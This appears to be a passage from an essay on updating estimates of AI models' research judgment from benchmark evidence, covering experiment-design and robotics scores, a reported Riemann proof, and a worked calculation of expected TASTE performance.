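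Research judgment should have separate rows for designing experiments and judging proposals on paper, because only designing experiments gives a model regular feedback. The row for experimental design should be closer to software. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight machine-learning problems while a separate coding agent ran them. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

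The evidence on physical tasks is the hardest to reconcile with the ranking. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, the largest percentage-point gain between the two models in Anthropic's table. The four models with scores on FrontierCode, the RLI and RoboDojo also rank in the same order on all three. But four models is a very small sample, three of them come from one company, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes controlling real robots difficult. Even with these limitations, the results suggest that 0.1 may be too low.

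All of these comparisons are weaker evidence than a forecast, because someone who already knows about the HAWK attack will naturally rank cryptanalysis near the top. A ranking of five skills fixed in advance has only a 1 in 120 chance of matching a random order exactly, but that figure doesn't apply to a ranking made after the results are known. The HAWK attack also came before the Riemann proof and used a named model that may not be the one that produced the proof. A fair test would record the ranking and the correlations now, then compare them with scores from the next generation of models.

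### Reporting an update

A report should let a reader repeat the calculation and disagree with a particular step. It should also give the test conditions beside the score, because they can change the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one benchmark with the test organization's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

For example, we can estimate how well the system behind the Riemann proof would judge safety proposals. We assume that its contemporaries would average 52% on a very long version of TASTE, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A z-score of +1.9 and a correlation of 0.25 raise the estimate by 0.25 × 1.9 × 5, or about 2.4 points, to 54%. The 95% range is 45% to 64%, still well below the researchers' 77%.

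The proof leaves 94% of the variance in this skill unexplained. Adding another mathematics test that correlates 0.8 with the proof and 0.25 with this skill would reduce that only to 93%. Running TASTE on the system would reduce it to about 50%, and a version of TASTE with four times as many pairs would reduce it to 21%.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger alternative, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals and soundness scores from conference reviewers. If its correlation with the proof is also 0.25, its correlation with judging safety proposals would have to be above about 0.7 for it to be better than the existing TASTE.

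| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Score | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude, version not named, with expert guidance and an automatic checker; treated as +1.9 among contemporaries |
| Checks made | Several proof checkers accepted it; people had named the problem in advance; no earlier proof existed to copy; an attempt reported in August had failed |
| Correlation assumed, and why | 0.25, because both tasks involve choosing promising ideas, but Alpöge made some of the choices and proposals have no automatic checker |
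| Estimate with range | 54% on TASTE, up from 52%, with a 95% range of 45% to 64% |
| Next test | TASTE on the same system, with more pairs, more time per proposal and web search |
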